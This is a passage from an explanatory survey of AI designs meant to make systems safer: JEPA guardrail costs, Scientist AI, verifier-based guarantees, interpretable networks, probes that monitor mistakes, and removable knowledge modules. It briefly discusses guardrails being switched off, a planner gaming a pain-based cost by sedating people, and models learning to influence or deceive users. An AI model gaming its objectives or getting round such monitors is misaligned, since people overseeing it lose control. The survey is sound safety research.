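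A penalty proportional to the distance itself would stop the cart exactly at the line if its weight were at least 2. But to choose that weight, the designer must know how much the cart could gain by crossing. If the goal were more valuable, a weight of 2 would be too small to stop the cart at the line.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He warns that the agent's basic drives could become hard to control if the configurator could modify them in complex ways. But his formula lets the configurator choose the weights, and a weight of zero would switch a guardrail off. A safe version would need to give each guardrail a minimum weight that the configurator cannot lower.

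The fast mode leaves a bigger gap, because it uses neither the world model nor the cost. Its network has learned from plans that took the guardrails into account, but nothing checks its actions against the guardrails when it acts. In an unfamiliar situation, it could fail like any other trained network.

### Results on robots and in simulation

Meta's V-JEPA 2 has produced the main evidence on real robots. Meta trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video and froze it. It then added a 300-million-parameter predictor that takes the robot's action as input (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). This second stage used less than 62 hours of robot video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

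The system then controlled robot arms in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data. *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that it completed between 65% and 80% of its pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects. These were simple tasks in controlled settings. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts the planning time at about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generates video frames. The comparison supports LeCun's case for predicting representations, but 16 seconds per action is still too slow for tasks that require quick reactions. In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

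The newest results come partly from AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, the company had no product or research results of its own when it announced $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026. In October, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) presented a version with several levels, an idea from LeCun's original paper. Each level predicts in steps twice as long as the level below and learns its own, more abstract representation. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the next level down.

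They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that navigates a maze from images. The robot succeeded in 18% of tasks with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. Two comparisons show that the longer steps and the abstract representations both mattered. When all levels shared one representation, three levels did only a little more than half as well. When the planner kept to short steps and used a more abstract space only to measure its distance to the goal, the three-level model succeeded in at most 22% of tasks.

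The gain was less consistent elsewhere. In a simulated task of pushing a block, the version with three levels did badly, probably because the short recordings left too little training data for the upper level. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to videos of real robots, but they compared its plans with recorded movements and did not have a robot carry them out.

Planning still takes a lot of computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) notes that at each level H-JEPA starts from 25 to 800 candidate sequences of actions and refines them for 30 to 90 rounds to choose the next ten steps of movement. *WARP-JEPA* replaces the refinement with a network that proposes several plans at once, from which the system picks the best. A guardrail can't select a safe plan if the network hasn't proposed one, so the proposals are important for safety.

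Researchers outside LeCun's circle have also improved the design. *Hamiltonian JEPA* (Zoabi, Ali and Wolf, 2026) argues that a single representation should not have to serve both perception and control. Its model has a separate state for control and scored 91.9% on a cube-moving task, compared with 79.3% for the baseline.

None of this requires replacing the Transformer. The predictors in V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA are Transformers, and LeCun recommended Transformer blocks for long-range predictions about interacting objects. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), a rival world model that generates images and video, is also a Transformer. The architectural change is in how the networks are connected, while whether to predict representations or pixels is a choice of training objective.

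These systems also cover only part of LeCun's plan. They have perception, a world model and a planner, but the cost in H-JEPA is just the distance to a goal, with no fixed terms for safety. Its results therefore provide evidence about capability but almost none about whether the guardrails would work. In September, Michael Rabbat, a vice president at AMI Labs and a co-author of *H-JEPA*, described the company as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

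### Who writes the cost

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that LeCun leaves the hardest problem unsolved. The intrinsic cost works somewhat like a person's innate drives, and nobody knows how to write one that would make a very capable planner do what people want. For example, a term that penalises pain in people's faces could lead a robot to help them, sedate them or avoid looking at them, since all three lower the cost. A more powerful planner makes this worse because it searches through more plans, including ones the designer never thought of.

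*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by suggesting changes to the architecture. It points out that people also mistake harmful plans for clever ones, so the problem is unsolved even without AI. It recommends that AI systems reason from scientific theories, including theories of psychology and ethics, instead of intuitive guesses, and that people and AI systems continually work out their disagreements about those theories. But it calls these measures "responses" rather than "solutions", and they don't tell a designer what to write in the cost module.

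LeCun generally answers such worries by saying that AI safety, like aircraft safety, is an engineering problem in which designers add safeguards and improve them as faults appear. This approach is reasonable for a warehouse robot, but less reassuring for a system so capable that its first serious fault could be very hard to undo.

A related difficulty is that a cost term can only take account of what the representation contains. In H-JEPA experiments in one simulated environment, a second object moved independently and occasionally jumped to a random place. The model's higher levels retained little information about it because they could not predict its position far ahead. The same could happen with a person walking through a warehouse. As a partial remedy, LeCun's paper suggests training the system to predict specific variables that designers know to be important.

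Even a fixed cost function would therefore depend on training. A designer can write "stay away from people", but some trained component has to identify people in the vectors that the perception module produces. If developers retrain that module, the same fixed function may start to measure something else. Separate modules make it clear where the goal is supposed to be, but developers still have to decide what the goal should be and check whether the system interprets it correctly, as they do with a language model.

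### Prediction without goals

A more radical option is to build a system that does not pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its world model would produce theories to explain data, and a second component would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty. If two theories fit the evidence equally well and only one predicts that a drug is harmful, the system should estimate the probability of harm at about 50%.

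LeCun's design would resemble the system that Bengio and colleagues propose if its cost and actor modules were removed. Bengio and colleagues differ from him mainly in seeing the pursuit of goals as the source of the danger, and they would rather leave goals out than restrain how a system pursues them. They expect their system to be useful for scientific research, including AI safety research, and as a guardrail on AI agents that other developers build anyway.

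As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. The limit would have to be lower for agents that take more actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 63%.

People could also use a pure predictor as part of an agent. A user could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. Together, the user and the predictor would pursue the user's goal, even though the predictor would have no goals of its own.

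The division into two components is an architectural choice, though both components could be Transformers. Whether the system lacks goals depends mostly on training, because a network with the right components could still learn to influence people if its developers rewarded it for answers that users liked. The 2025 paper proposes Scientist AI but does not present a working version.

### Guarantees from a verifier

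David Dalrymple and colleagues want evidence of safety that doesn't depend on how an AI system works inside. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components: a world model, a safety specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

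Suppose the cart moves on an uneven floor, so each move may be up to 10% shorter or longer than planned. The specification forbids the cart to cross the three-metre line, so the verifier approves a plan only if 1.1 times the planned distance, the worst case, is at most 3 metres. It accepts two moves of 1.35 metres, which could take the cart at most 2.97 metres, and rejects two moves of 1.5 metres. A more valuable goal cannot outweigh this limit, as it could outweigh a term in LeCun's cost.

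The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If someone pushes the cart and the model doesn't include pushes, the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, though not the whole world, and where feasible to include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. Building such a model is ordinary engineering for a cart, but for a system that talks to millions of people, someone would have to model how those people react to what it writes. Writing the specification also raises Byrnes's problem again, though a list of things that must never happen may be easier to write than a full account of what people want.

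This is mainly a proposal about verification, because the verifier can check a plan from a Transformer as well as one from any other network. Architecture matters only if some designs make it easier to produce a world model that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn such models from experience. It cites earlier research in which learned models had a measurable error and agents improved their behaviour with a guarantee of safety. Both are parts of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, but the 2026 paper still presents combining them as a vision for future work.

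## Networks built to be easier to interpret

A separate cost module is only as reliable as the vectors it receives, and people can check those vectors only if they know what the vectors represent. With an ordinary Transformer, researchers mostly try to work out what the vectors represent after training. Some researchers instead change the network's design before training, so that the trained network has parts people can interpret.

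### More features than neurons

Suppose a network has to store three features of a text in a vector with only two entries. It can give each feature its own direction:

| Feature | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| In French | 1 | 0 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Contains a list | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer checks for a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If the text is in French and has neither of the other features, the stored vector is (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer detects only French. For a French legal text, the vector is the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the layer detects both features at half strength. If the text has all three features, the directions add up to (0, 0) and the layer detects none of them. The scheme works as long as most features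 are absent from most texts.

Researchers call this superposition, and Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated it in small networks in 2022. It is a leading explanation for why neurons, the individual entries of the wide vector in a feed-forward layer, are hard to interpret. One neuron may respond to legal language, Korean text and opening brackets because it helps to represent all three. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one whose parts are not tangled together.

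The usual way to interpret a trained model is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's internal vectors. The autoencoder converts each vector into a much longer one, sometimes with millions of entries, then reconstructs the original from it. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once, so each entry tends to stand for something recognisable. Researchers then trace how these entries affect one another.

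Gao and colleagues point out that the resulting explanations skip over calculations that researchers only partly understand, so a diagram may reflect the chosen method as well as the model. One earlier method needed thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, gave cleaner diagrams for models in commercial use. However, it did not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and it required a separate analysis for each prompt.

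### Holding most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle by giving each neuron very few connections. A neuron that can use only a few entries of the residual stream can't easily spread a concept over many of them. They trained small GPT-2-style Transformers on Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

After every training step, the software keeps the weights furthest from zero in each table and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the entries (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7) gives (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). Training still computes updates for the zeros, so a removed connection can return if its new weight is further from zero than that of a surviving one. The network starts with all its weights, and the share it keeps shrinks gradually during training. The method also limits the network's activity so that about a quarter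 of the values at each point are nonzero.

A mixture of experts is sparse in a different sense, because nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero.

To test whether the sparse networks were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. One was whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they extracted a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the job:

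1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, one entry of an attention head's vectors, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer carried information about the current text.
3. They trained the switches to keep the error on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible.
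4. They counted the edges, the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

They also ran the opposite test, removing only the circuit from the network. Performance on the task fell severely, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

### A circuit with nine edges

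The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow in full. Suppose the text so far is `x = 'cat`.

1. The first feed-forward layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, so it works as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
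3. The last token has a positive query whatever the text, so the head attends to whichever token has a high key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head copies the type to the last position, where a negative number favours a single mark and a positive number a double one.

In an example with made-up numbers, the opening quotation mark has an attention score of 8 and three other tokens each have a score of 0. Softmax then gives the quotation mark a weight of 2,981 / 2,984, or about 0.999. If the quotation mark's value is −1, the head outputs about −0.999 and the model closes the string with a single quotation mark.

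The two neurons and two attention entries at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so a label such as "quote detector" may be right for this task but incomplete in general.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail in predictable ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model can be expected to write one closing bracket too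 few. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list should cause it to write one too many.

Both attacks worked on the whole sparse model, not only the extracted circuit. Making the list longer also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. These attacks are stronger evidence of understanding than the small size of the circuits, because the researchers used their explanation to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. But they studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

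### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, in training and in use. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and they gain little from zeros scattered through a block. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones. They say it will be infeasible to train a leading model this way.

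If developers make a small model wider but keep the same number of nonzero weights, it predicts code better and its circuits get smaller, because the same connections are spread over more neurons. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than the 124 million weights in the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019.

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), extended the analysis without going to larger models. It tested whether people can explain a single weight without reference to one particular task. One weight can take part in many circuits, so an explanation that fits one task may miss what the weight does in others. The paper examined one of OpenAI's sparse models and two models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one ordinary, with the 70-million-parameter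 model Pythia as a further comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary ones.

Gao and colleagues see two uses for sparse models despite their inefficiency. One is to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that leading models share. The other is to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one with "bridges", which are learned translations between the two networks' vectors. In one experiment, they changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

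A bridged model could be limited to the behaviour that matters most for safety, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. This seems more practical than explaining a whole model, but a circuit for deception would probably be far larger than one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues also concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Predictions routed through named concepts

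A concept bottleneck is a layer whose entries stand for concepts that people chose in advance. Suppose a network that classifies restaurant reviews gives "friendly staff" 0.9 and "long wait" 0.8. If the output layer has weights of 2 and −1.5 for these concepts, the score is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, which indicates a mildly positive review. A person can see how each concept affected the score and change either concept's value.

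Labelling the concepts is the expensive part, and one earlier method for text used GPT-4 to do it. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version that labels them without GPT-4 and can handle classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts. It also extends the idea from classifying text to generating it, which is much harder because nobody can list every concept a writer might need.

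The startup Guide Labs applied a looser version to a model with 8 billion parameters. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a concept module that sits between the last layer of a Transformer and its output:

1. Two small networks convert the token's final vector into a probability for each concept. One covers concepts that people have named, such as "legal" or "apology", and the other covers unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself.
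2. Each concept has a learned vector. The module multiplies every concept's vector by its probability and adds up the results.
3. The output layer receives this sum in place of the original vector and scores the possible next tokens.

A concept's contribution to a token's score is therefore a simple product:

contribution = w · (v · y)

Here w is the concept's probability, v is its vector, and y holds the output layer's weights for the token. If "legal" has a probability of 0.8 and its vector's dot product with the weights for "plaintiff" is 2.5, it adds 2.0 to the score of "plaintiff". Setting that probability to zero removes exactly 2.0, which makes "plaintiff" about seven times less likely relative to a token whose score doesn't change.

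The training labels apply to passages, because labelling every token would take too much work. The software therefore computes the probability that a concept appears at least once in a passage:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, P = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. Training raises P if the passage has the label. Another part of the training objective discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones.

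Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without the module, on the same data. They report that the module lowered accuracy slightly, by about the same amount at each size. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes the full model, which the company released in February 2026. It was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and has about 33,000 named and 100,000 unnamed concepts. Its average score on seven tests was higher than those of Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and it used less computation to train. This shows that the design can produce a working language model, but it does not show that the design can compete with current models, because the two it was compared with date from 2023.

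### Where information can leak

Guide Labs reports that the concept module contributes more than 84% of what determines Steerling's output tokens. The rest comes from a residual path, which carries whatever the concepts leave out. Removing this path had only a small effect on several tests. But a small average effect does not rule out the cases that matter for safety, since a model could use the path rarely and still depend on it for certain answers.

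The 84% also combines named and unnamed concepts. Ismail and colleagues trained the unnamed ones to reconstruct whatever the named ones had missed. There are 100,000 unnamed concepts, while the internal vectors of a model this size typically have a few thousand entries, so in principle they could reproduce almost anything the Transformer had computed. If they supply most of the 84%, people would still have to interpret features after training, though that may be easier than in an ordinary model. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unnamed concepts for British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" in six languages.

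Even a named concept can carry extra information, because its probability is a number, not just a yes or no. A network could use 0.71 and 0.73 for "legal" to distinguish two things that have nothing to do with law. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) found this leakage in concept bottlenecks for simpler tasks. Steerling detects its named concepts well. Given one text with a concept and one without, it ranks the text with the concept higher about 96% of the time. Even with that accuracy, the same probabilities could also encode other information.

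A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection to *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to show the right concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts did not drive its decisions. This is partly wrong about *Steerling-8B*, because the concepts' contributions do determine the token's score, apart from the residual path. The objection is stronger when applied to the concepts' labels, since training may attach the word "legal" to a number that has a broader or different role.

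The module's position is probably a bigger limitation for safety than any of these leaks. It comes after the last layer, so it shows which concepts lead to the next word but not how the earlier layers selected those concepts. Suppose a model gives a user bad financial advice. The concepts "finance" and "polite" might explain every word of the answer, even though the ordinary Transformer layers before the module determined that the advice would be bad.

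### Three changes to the feed-forward layer

Elhage and colleagues met an earlier form of this problem in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced the function that the feed-forward layer applies to its wide vector x:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The function preserves activity concentrated in one neuron and suppresses activity spread over many. For the vector (4, 0, 0, 0), softmax gives the first entry a weight of 0.95, so it becomes 3.8. For (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same magnitude, every weight is 0.25 and every entry falls to 0.5. Training therefore favours features that have a neuron to themselves.

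More of the neurons became easy to interpret, but the change also made the model less capable until the researchers added a normalisation step. That step can enlarge the suppressed values again, so a feature spread faintly over many neurons could still reach later layers. Elhage and colleagues warned that their method might make some features more readable by hiding others more deeply. Counting readable neurons would not reveal this, so researchers also have to test how much of the model's behaviour those neurons explain.

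Bilinear layers make the mathematics simpler without forcing features into separate neurons. A bilinear layer is a gated feed-forward layer without the Swish function, so each output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For example, if the two vectors it multiplies have corresponding entries x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, their product is x₁² − x₂². Researchers can therefore calculate the effect of every pair of inputs from the weights, without running the model on examples. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used only a small classifier's weights to design images that fooled it. The approach covers one layer at a time. In a full language model, attention and normalisation come between the layers, and combining layers creates products of products that soon become too numerous to read.

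Developers can also make the experts in a mixture of experts so small that each has room for only one kind of content. *Monet* (Park and colleagues, 2024) used 262,144 experts in each layer. To store so many, it keeps 512 versions of each half of an expert and treats every pairing as a separate expert. The largest Monet model had about 4 billion parameters, far more than the sparse Transformers. Gao and colleagues are interested in combining the two methods, partly because a network that leaves most of its weights unused for each token has less need for superposition. But small experts may still be hard to interpret, because the network may spread a concept over several of them.

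### What counts as better understanding

OpenAI's sparse models and Steerling are at opposite ends of a tradeoff between detail and scale.

| | Weight-sparse Transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest readable model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 8 billion parameters |
| Cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the same ability | A small, constant loss of accuracy |
| What people can read | Each step of a small calculation | The concepts behind each output token |
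| Evidence of understanding | Researchers predicted new mistakes | The model detects named concepts in text |

The developers produced the evidence in the last row, and only the sparse models' evidence involves people predicting something. A more convincing test would use people who had no part in building the model. One group would receive its circuits or concepts, another would receive only examples of its answers, and both would predict what it does on new inputs. If the first group did no better, the readable parts would be of little use for oversight. The test should include inputs where the model behaves badly, because its ordinary answers are often easy to guess.

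### Readability without a special design

Among ordinary Transformers, some may be easier to monitor than others, even though nobody designed them for it. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested whether a simple monitor could detect a model's mistakes from its internal vectors. The obvious warning sign is low confidence, meaning that the model gives even its most likely next token a low probability. Carmichael wanted to know what the internal vectors add to that:

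1. For each token in a set of Wikipedia articles, he measured the model's prediction error, its confidence, and the size of its internal vector.
2. He used the last two to estimate the error and marked the tokens where the real error was larger than the estimate.
3. He trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the entries in one layer's vector, to identify the marked tokens.
4. He measured how well the probe's ranking of tokens matched the ranking by error, after correcting for confidence and vector size. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

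This correction lowered the score in GPT-2 from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models from six families, it removed 60% of the score on average. A developer who skips it may therefore overestimate how much an internal monitor adds to what is already visible in the output.

The remaining signal varied a great deal between models. Carmichael treats scores below about 0.15 as too weak to count.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Score |
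|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.31 |

The Pythia models are the most useful comparison because their developers trained them on the same text with nearly the same procedure. All three versions with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.1, including one trained on a copy of the data without duplicates. The six other versions scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Size can't explain the difference, since the 1B model scored higher despite being between the low-scoring versions in size. More flexible probes didn't recover the signal either.

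The title overstates these results. The two Pythia models with 24 layers are also the only ones with 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layers from the effect of heads. Carmichael calculates that if two of the eight sizes were labelled at random, the chance of getting such a large gap would be 1 in 28. That figure is meaningful only if he chose the 24-layer models before he saw the scores, because picking the two lowest scorers afterwards would always produce the largest gap.

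Training also matters. Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B all have 32 layers and 32 heads, but their scores range from 0.09 to 0.31. The signal can also disappear during training. Pythia 1.4B's score fell from 0.31 after 1,000 training steps to 0.11 at the end. Its text predictions kept improving over that period, so developers who track only prediction error would not notice the loss.

The monitor is of some practical use where the signal survives. A probe trained on the Wikipedia articles caught about one in eight of the confident mistakes on question-answering tests that a confidence check had missed, while flagging 20% of the answers. These are errors in predicting or answering, not deception or harmful intent, so a model with a high score could still be hard to monitor for those. The easiest step for developers is to run this kind of probe at several points in training, alongside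 the usual tests of ability. If the signal starts to fade, they can go back to an earlier copy and change the training or the shape of the network.

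## Networks with parts that can be removed or kept apart

Developers usually restrict a language model by training it to refuse certain requests, or by running a second model that blocks harmful answers. Both methods leave the knowledge in the network, where a clever prompt or further training may bring it out. Some researchers instead try to confine dangerous knowledge to a known part of the network, so that developers can delete that part or switch it on only for people they trust. Others similarly separate the text whose commands the model should follow from all other text, by representing the two differently inside the network.

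### Choosing where a network learns

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight that contributed to a wrong prediction, so knowledge of a subject ends up spread across the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which data change which weights. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. The developer labels the training texts on the target subject, such as virology.
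2. The developer reserves some of the network's neurons for that subject.
3. The whole network processes every text, but when a text has the label, a mask sets the updates to all the other weights to zero.
4. After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons.

Suppose a tiny network scores the right answer to a biology question as g + r, where g is a general weight and r is a reserved one. Both weights start at 0, the target score is 4, and each update changes a weight by half the remaining error.

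| Biology texts seen | Ordinary training (g, r) | Masked training (g, r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3.5 |

Deleting r after ordinary training leaves a score of 2, so half the knowledge survives. After masked training it leaves 0.

Suppose the developer fails to label the fourth biology text. Both weights change, but the remaining error is only 0.5, so g rises to 0.25. If the same text had come first, g would have risen to 2. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part handles a subject well, the other weights have little left to learn from unlabelled texts on that subject. Absorption is the main reason to prefer this method to data filtering, which leaves the labelled texts out of training, because a filtered model learns from every text that the filter misses.

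Their experiments supported this in a small model trained on children's stories, where they tried to remove what the model had learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

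A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters gave a less clear-cut result. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so it initially harmed general ability more. They then repaired the model with a little training on general text, and retrained it on two virology texts to see whether the knowledge returned easily. The error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on general text.

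### Removing biology from a small model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, introduced an improved version of the method, called selective gradient masking. The earlier version blocked the error signal on its way back through the network, which also disturbed the updates to other weights. The new version calculates all the updates normally, then discards the unwanted ones. It also switches off the reserved part for some ordinary texts, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

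Their largest model had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. For comparison, they trained other models on filtered data. A weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

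The table shows how much each method set the model back, measured in training computation. A figure of 99% means the model predicts such texts only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

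The negative figures arise because the filtered models received the same amount of training on fewer subjects and got better at those. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, with a small loss of general knowledge (reported elsewhere in the paper as 6%). It kept much more of the related subjects than the strict filter did.

Masking has a clearer advantage when the labels are poor. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to be removed. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish. This share fell as models got bigger, though the models tested ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With perfect labels,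 filtering removed Spanish as well as masking did and damaged English less.

Perfect labels are unlikely in practice. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of the texts it flags are harmless. Filtering with it removes over 8% of the training data.

A developer might also want to keep the complete model for trusted users, such as medical researchers. The settings in the table are bad for this, because the model was 85% behind an ordinary one in biology before anything was deleted. With looser masking, it was 30% behind before deletion and 88% behind afterwards. A developer who wants the complete model to be good at biology has to accept less thorough removal.

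### One model with several levels of access

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that adds a small module for each sensitive subject beside the feed-forward network in every layer. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no learned router. The label on each training text determines which module trains, and the developer decides which modules each user gets.

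The GRAM experiments used models of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each of the four modules can be kept or removed, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering the training data takes a separate run for each version. GRAM nearly matched filtering at both removing the chosen knowledge and keeping the rest. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM was clearly better at removal. Its models predicted texts on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

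Much of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English, which it learns from other texts, so even 60% is a better result for a removed subject than it may sound. Roland and colleagues suggest that this reliance on ordinary English explains why removal looked more thorough as they scaled their models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models gain more from specialist knowledge, so removing it worsens their predictions more.

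A simpler method trains a model without the sensitive subjects and then adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each subject. It matched GRAM when the labels were complete. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once, and with half the labels missing they were no better than filtering. The case for building the modules in from the start therefore depends on labels being imperfect or users needing several subjects at once.

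### Experts that data owners can withdraw

FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe in *FlexOlmo*, keeps the parts of a network separate from the beginning. They designed it for organisations such as hospitals, which may want to improve a shared model but cannot hand over their data:

1. The developer trains a public model, which had 7 billion parameters in their experiments.
2. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward layers to make a new expert, and trains it on private data next to the public expert. All the public weights stay frozen.
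3. The owner also trains a vector that scores how well the new expert suits a token.
4. The developer collects the experts and uses their vectors as the router of a mixture of experts.

The experts are trained separately, but they work together because each was trained to be compatible with the same public model. Training them without the public model lowered the combined model's average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

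Keeping the data apart measurably lowers performance. With four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, above the public model alone (36.9) but below an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together (51.5). The ordinary mixture used twice as much computation, though, and scored 46.3 when trained with the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data. Running several experts at once also takes more computation. In another test, a version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much as a standard model trained with the same computation, though it scored higher (52.8 compared with 49.8).

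The developer withdraws an expert by deleting it and its vector. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. The removal is more certain than with gradient routing, because no other expert ever trained on the withdrawn data. However, it removes only what the model learned from that data. The public model may have learned the same facts from other sources, so a developer who wanted to confine a dangerous subject to a removable expert would still need to filter the public data well.

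### Marking instructions and data differently

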